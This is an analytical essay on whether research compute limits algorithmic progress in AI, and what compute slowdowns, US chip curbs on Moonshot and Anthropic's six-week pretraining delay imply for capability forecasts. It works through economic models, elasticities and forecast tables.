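A laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments by making its full-size runs smaller. Training compute is in the denominator of *E*, so cutting full-size runs from 10²⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP while keeping the same research compute allows 1,000 times as many near-frontier experiments. If the laboratory aims for a fixed level of capability, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms halves the compute each full-size run needs and doubles the number of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this gain cancels out only because the laboratory keeps its training compute the same and builds a more capable model.

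In exchange, the laboratory gives up a factor of a thousand in training compute. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, making up for this takes a little over six years, or about seven and a half months if the extra experiments make progress ten times faster. This could be a good trade for a laboratory with many AI researchers and few chips.

Running more experiments at a fixed size, instead of larger ones, would be a worse trade if important discoveries require large models. Researchers probably could not have developed reasoning models or tool use with models the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran, because models that small would have failed at nearly every attempt. A laboratory that stopped increasing the size of its largest experiments might also miss methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The frontier-experiments version is therefore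 more convincing as a description of what laboratories have chosen to do than as a fixed limit on what they could do.

### Imagined laboratories with slow researchers

Because there is so little data, some people in the debate have turned to thought experiments. The forum post that prompted the original comment about near-frontier experiments compares three imaginary companies, each with about 10 million H100-years of compute. One H100-year is the work one H100 chip does in a year.

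| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Like today's laboratories | Like the world's best 100 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so the chips seem 50 times slower to them.

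Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less in its week than the normal company does in its year. The post guesses that the normal company could match the slow company's output in at most about a tenth of its year. If worse and slower researchers hold progress back that much, better and faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount, unless human researchers happen to be at the exact level where further improvement stops helping. The post estimates that the automated company would progress about 20 times as fast as the normal one.

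The same reasoning applies to hypothetical aliens who have OpenAI's computers but think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. They might conclude from a low elasticity that thinking faster would hardly help them, but human laboratories would show them to be wrong.

In the forum debate, Davidson defended the frontier-experiments version by answering that the aliens would not have time to write code for all the experiments their computers could run, so they wouldn't ask for more chips. Human researchers do, which suggests that compute already limits them. Davidson still considers the alien example one of the best arguments against the frontier-experiments version. Even very slow researchers could use extra compute by having a program search through many model designs automatically.

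The comparison is also unfair to the slow company, which has 625,000 chips per researcher, because nobody has developed ways of working that suit such a ratio. A field that had always had few researchers and plentiful chips would have automated much more of its work and would lose less from having slow staff. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much researchers matter in the long run. It also depends on people's guesses about companies that have never existed, so it is more useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs than for measuring an elasticity.

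### Experiments on compute budgets

Researchers had not settled the question by late 2026. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. From the limited data, they conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier runs, but they say it is unclear whether it does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could limit progress but leaves it out of its model.

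In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 elasticity estimates as inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff and compare the teams' progress. Randomisation would solve a basic problem with the existing data, which is that compute, staff and training runs grew together and were all chosen by companies. It would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of the number of human researchers.

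Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answer for doubling both would show whether larger efforts suffer from duplication. But the answers would reveal little about the elasticity, because few managers could guess the effect of a doubling precisely enough. With equal weights, twice as many researchers raise research effort by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 respectively, and these differences would be much easier to tell apart.

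A randomised trial would also have to record what the teams did with their compute. A team with ten times the budget could run ten times as many experiments, or the same number at ten times the size. To find out whether the larger experiments were necessary, the laboratory could require some teams to keep their experiments small and then test every team's best ideas in a much larger model. Only organisations that can afford near-frontier runs could carry out that test at the scale that matters most.

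## What faster hardware does to capability forecasts

Until laboratories run such trials, forecasters have to guess how much extra compute helps research. Faster hardware can raise capabilities in two ways: developers can train larger final models, and researchers can use the hardware for experiments that lead to better methods. Forecasters often combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

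effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more compute the methods of a given starting year would need to match current methods. Larger final runs raise training compute regardless of how researchers design their experiments. Parkinson's law matters for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers who enlarge every experiment in step with the hardware may learn no more than before.

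### Two tenfold rises in research compute

Suppose that a laboratory has done research at a steady rate for five years. Its research compute then rises tenfold and stays at the new level for two years, before rising tenfold again and staying there for another two. The number of researchers doesn't change, and the compute for final runs rises by the same factors. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency is proportional to all the research the laboratory has ever done, so that each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare three assumptions about experiments:

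- Experiments grow with the frontier, so the laboratory runs no more of them than before and learns no more from each. Research output stays at 1.
- Researchers size their experiments for the best return. In the earlier model of run sizes, each tenfold rise then multiplies output by 10^*b*, or about 2 if *b* is 0.3.
- Experiments stay the same size and remain just as useful. The laboratory runs ten times as many after each rise, and output rises tenfold.

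For the laboratory that sizes its experiments for the best return, the four years add 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 years' worth of research at the old rate. Adding the original five years gives 17, so algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 17/5, or 3.4.

| Experiments | Output after one rise | Output after two | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
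| Grow with the frontier | 1 | 1 | 1.8× | 180× |
| Sized for the best return | 2 | 4 | 3.4× | 340× |
| Stay the same size | 10 | 100 | 45× | 4,500× |

After four years, the highest forecast of effective compute is 25 times the lowest. If hardware then stayed the same for two more years, the highest would be 39 times the lowest, because the laboratory with the most useful experiments would still be learning 100 times as fast.

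The forecast for experiments of the best size is much closer to the lowest forecast than to the highest, but it depends on *b*. With *b* = 0.5, output reaches 10 after two rises and effective compute grows about 630-fold.

The laboratories in the first two rows also run the same number of experiments, so a forecaster couldn't tell which of the two forecasts to use by counting experiments.

The highest forecast requires preparing 100 times as many experiments. In the run-size model, where a researcher spends two days preparing each experiment, hardware that is 100 times faster allows only 1.4 times as many experiments of the old size. So with the same human staff, the forecast is believable only if software does most of the preparation, as agents did in the speedrun and autoresearch projects.

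### Whether hardware drives algorithmic progress

The idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms is older than the current debate about AI laboratories. On the blog Overcoming Bias in 2013, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate. This puzzled him, because huge companies develop hardware through coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy from one another. He considered four explanations:

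- Both are digital technologies, which engineers can reason about formally. But many other digital technologies had improved more slowly.
- Both fields benefit from better software tools. But people who described the two fields rarely gave such tools much of the credit.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of hardware possible. This did not match what Hanson had heard about hardware.
- There are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore on existing machines. Better hardware lets researchers test more of them, and some turn out to beat the best existing methods.

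Hanson thought the last explanation fitted best. It conflicts with the constant-count claim because it requires researchers to test more ideas as hardware improves. He later added that people might already know of better algorithms that couldn't work on smaller machines, perhaps because of their high fixed overhead. Faster hardware would then let people use those algorithms even if nobody ran any more experiments, which is compatible with the constant-count claim.

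Hanson's evidence came from comparisons on particular problems. On one production-planning benchmark, solutions became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms improved about 1.5 times as fast as the processors. Hanson also quoted estimates by Katja Grace that hardware accounted for about half the progress in chess programs and in several physics simulations, although those simulations were already known to have gained from better software. Similar growth rates don't show that hardware caused the improvement in algorithms, and Hanson presented his explanation as a hypothesis.

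Gains in serial hardware had slowed while gains in parallel hardware had not, so he expected from the hypothesis that progress in serial algorithms would slow and progress in parallel algorithms would continue. If gains in parallel hardware later slowed, progress in parallel algorithms should slow too. The hypothesis also suggested that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, and that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

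Algorithms and hardware no longer improve at similar rates for language models if hardware is measured by performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so the logarithmic growth rate for algorithms is 3.7 times as high. The compute used for the largest models has grown fourfold to fivefold a year, which is much closer to the rate for algorithms, but most of that growth came from higher spending and longer runs. If hardware drives progress in methods, a forecast therefore needs to account for the total compute available to researchers as well as its price.

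### Reading algorithmic gains as a separate trend

Past gains from better methods may have depended on growing compute, both to find the methods and to benefit from them. If so, a forecaster who expects compute to stop growing could overestimate progress by still adding a threefold gain each year from better methods.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates show how much the second kind of dependence could matter. The total gain they estimate, averaged over 2012 to 2023, is about 2.1-fold a year for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but only 1.3-fold for one using 10¹⁶ FLOP. A participant in the forum debate about such methods concluded that moving to larger scales had sustained the pace of algorithmic progress, and that returns would fall much more steeply if compute stayed constant.

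Another participant replied that researchers originally found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention with runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly ten million times smaller than current final runs. On this view, returns that vary with scale are not a problem if careful small experiments can predict them. But these three methods are unusually large single advances, which are probably easier to detect than typical ones, and laboratories have since refined them with larger experiments.

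These positions lead to different forecasts depending on what happens to compute. If laboratories stopped enlarging their final runs but kept buying chips for research, they might find new methods as quickly as before but gain less from each. If they kept enlarging final runs while their research budget stayed fixed, the main danger would be running out of good methods to use in those runs.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared computing resources with research output over several decades. The stock of computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, but the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. They explain the ratio of five to one with a production function,

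output = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*),

where *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant jobs, and *A* is productivity. If *L* and *A* stay the same, output grows at *α* times the rate of computing power. With *α* = 0.20, five doublings of computing power double output once, which takes ten years. A tenfold rise in compute would raise output by 10^0.2, or 1.6-fold, and two such rises would raise it 2.5-fold. That is a little below the forecast for experiments of the best size.

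Douglas and Verstyuk set *α* to 0.20 based on the share that research and development organisations did not spend on pay, since *α* equals capital's share of income in a competitive market. They did not fit it to the papers and patents. But AI laboratories spend far more of their money on compute than a typical research organisation does. The calculation also relies on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

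The ratio also fits some measures of output better than others. Benchmark results are closer to what capability forecasts try to predict, and Douglas and Verstyuk's index of them, built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Patents have grown about as fast since 2012. One likely reason is that AI's share of all computing rose, while the model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI researchers' compute grew much faster than the national stock, benchmark results could improve quickly even if *α* is 0.20.

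### A forecast in which compute growth slows

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth in compute was likely to slow soon, because investors unsure of their returns would expand in smaller steps and larger projects would take longer to go from plan to product.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. At 50 percent reliability, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

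The model has two equations. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, so

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*),

where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is research compute. With *β* above zero, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research compute is the only input that limits progress in methods. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because more AI researchers would not help.

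Dividing the rate of improvement by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. For this rate to stay constant, *E*^*λ* has to grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. In the long run, therefore,

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*.

If training and research compute both grow at rate *g*, the time horizon grows at rate

*ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*,

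where *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *ε* stayed constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizons. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference: halving compute growth then slows time horizons by about 45 percent.

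The model uses raw research compute, without adjusting for how large an experiment has to be. If the number of useful experiments stayed constant as compute grew, and researchers learned no more from each one than before, the same equation would predict steadily slower algorithmic progress, because improvements get harder to find. The steady growth of time horizons fits that prediction poorly, though the two could be consistent if larger experiments led to larger improvements or if growing numbers of researchers compensated for the slowdown.

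To test whether *ε* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods at every size. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On a log-log plot, a single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each developer had divided compute between model size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

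The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

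Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. The delays also depend heavily on *ε*. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that *ε* falls as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

It is too early to test these delays, since the projected slowdown does not begin until about 2028, and OpenAI's commitments for 2026 show no slowdown. Time horizons, however, have grown faster than the old trend. According to the Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic says they now double about every four months. By Anthropic's account, Claude 3 Opus could reliably complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, while Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. That 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings, took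 less than three years and would have taken more than four at the old rate.

Faster compute growth probably doesn't explain all of this. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research and development compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so compute would have to grow about eightfold a year for time horizons to double every four months. OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the part it used for research and development probably grew only about threefold in 2025. The comparison is loose because it sets Anthropic's models against OpenAI's compute, but it suggests that something outside the model is contributing, such as new training methods or AI systems that speed up research.

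### How much a loss of compute would slow research

A sudden cut in compute has a different effect from slower growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a laboratory that loses most of its chips immediately does less research. If its compute then grows at the old rate, its progress gradually returns to the old rate too, but the laboratory stays behind where it would have been without the cut.

In the forum debate, one participant estimated that cutting compute fivefold would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, if the human researchers stayed the same. They assumed that research output is proportional to compute to the power of 0.5, so progress would slow by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. With an exponent of 0.43, based on a survey, it would slow by a factor of 2.0.

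The same participant expected a slowdown of about 3.5-fold once AI systems do all the research, because a laboratory with fewer chips can then run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. The calculation weights the loss of researchers less than the loss of experiments, since many researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

| Basis for the estimate | Power of compute | Slowdown from a fivefold cut |
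|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 1.4× |
| Run-size model with *b* = 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.6× |
| Forum estimate, using the survey | 0.43 | 2.0× |
| Forum estimate, human researchers | 0.50 | 2.2× |
| Forum estimate, AI researchers | 0.75 | 3.3× |
| Every experiment equally useful | 1.00 | 5.0× |

The forum participant rounded the 3.3 up to 3.5. A later simulation used a modified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of a tenfold cut to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs during a period of rapid AI progress. Progress slowed about sixfold in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. A power of 0.75 would give a similar slowdown, 5.6-fold.

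If a laboratory's compute falls fivefold and it shrinks its final runs by the same factor, the constant-count claim implies that it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Its methods should then improve at the old pace, though its models would be weaker because they would be trained with less compute.

### Moonshot and overseas chips

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, may soon face such a cut. It rents much of its computing power abroad, and an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute from advanced American chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual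 six months to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case K4 might not follow until the middle of 2027.

Losing half its compute would double Moonshot's interval if the interval depends mainly on how long it takes to train a model of a given size. If it depends mainly on finding better methods, a power of 0.43 implies that Moonshot would have to lose four-fifths of its compute for the interval to double. The source does not give the share of Moonshot's compute that comes from abroad.

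Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects US limits on overseas computing to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot plans to make K4 significantly larger than K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot keeps this plan with fewer chips, it will have to train for longer. Applied to a loss of compute, the constant-duration claim implies that Moonshot would instead shrink the model to fit its usual schedule. A longer interval between releases would not necessarily mean a longer run, because the interval also includes research, testing and post-training.

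Besides the chip rule, Moonshot has been delayed by difficulty with distillation, in which developers train a model on a more capable model's answers. Distillation has become harder for Moonshot since Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards. Moonshot can also learn from other companies' research, and a company that gets many of its methods from others loses less algorithmic progress when it cuts its own experiments. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them, for example by using distillation or methods that American laboratories have already proven.

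### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic continued its research during the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

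Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing, but expected it to make up for only some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

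Lifland's estimate is for a delay during which research and development continues, which leaves open what happens to the chips that would have trained the new model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would use them for post-training. They could also be used for experiments, but a rough calculation suggests that this would recover little of the lost time. If final runs take 10 percent of a laboratory's research and development compute, as they probably did at OpenAI in 2024, moving all of it to experiments raises research compute by a ninth. Over 42 days, the extra research is worth 1.3 days at the old rate if output grows with compute to the power of 0.3, and 4.7 days if it grows in proportion. These figures would be higher if the delayed run took a larger share, but the share would have to be very large to recover most of the six weeks.

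The research that would have continued anyway probably matters more. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project considers a longer-lasting limit on pretraining and warns that companies would keep finding better methods and accumulate unused ones. If the limit ended, they could catch up quickly, perhaps returning to something close to the original trend. A run that starts in January can similarly use whatever Anthropic's researchers learned in November and December.

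Delays to research have larger effects in the same group's modelling. Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it recurs with every new model and slows the search for better methods. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They think the longer wait has a modest effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than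 the new one.
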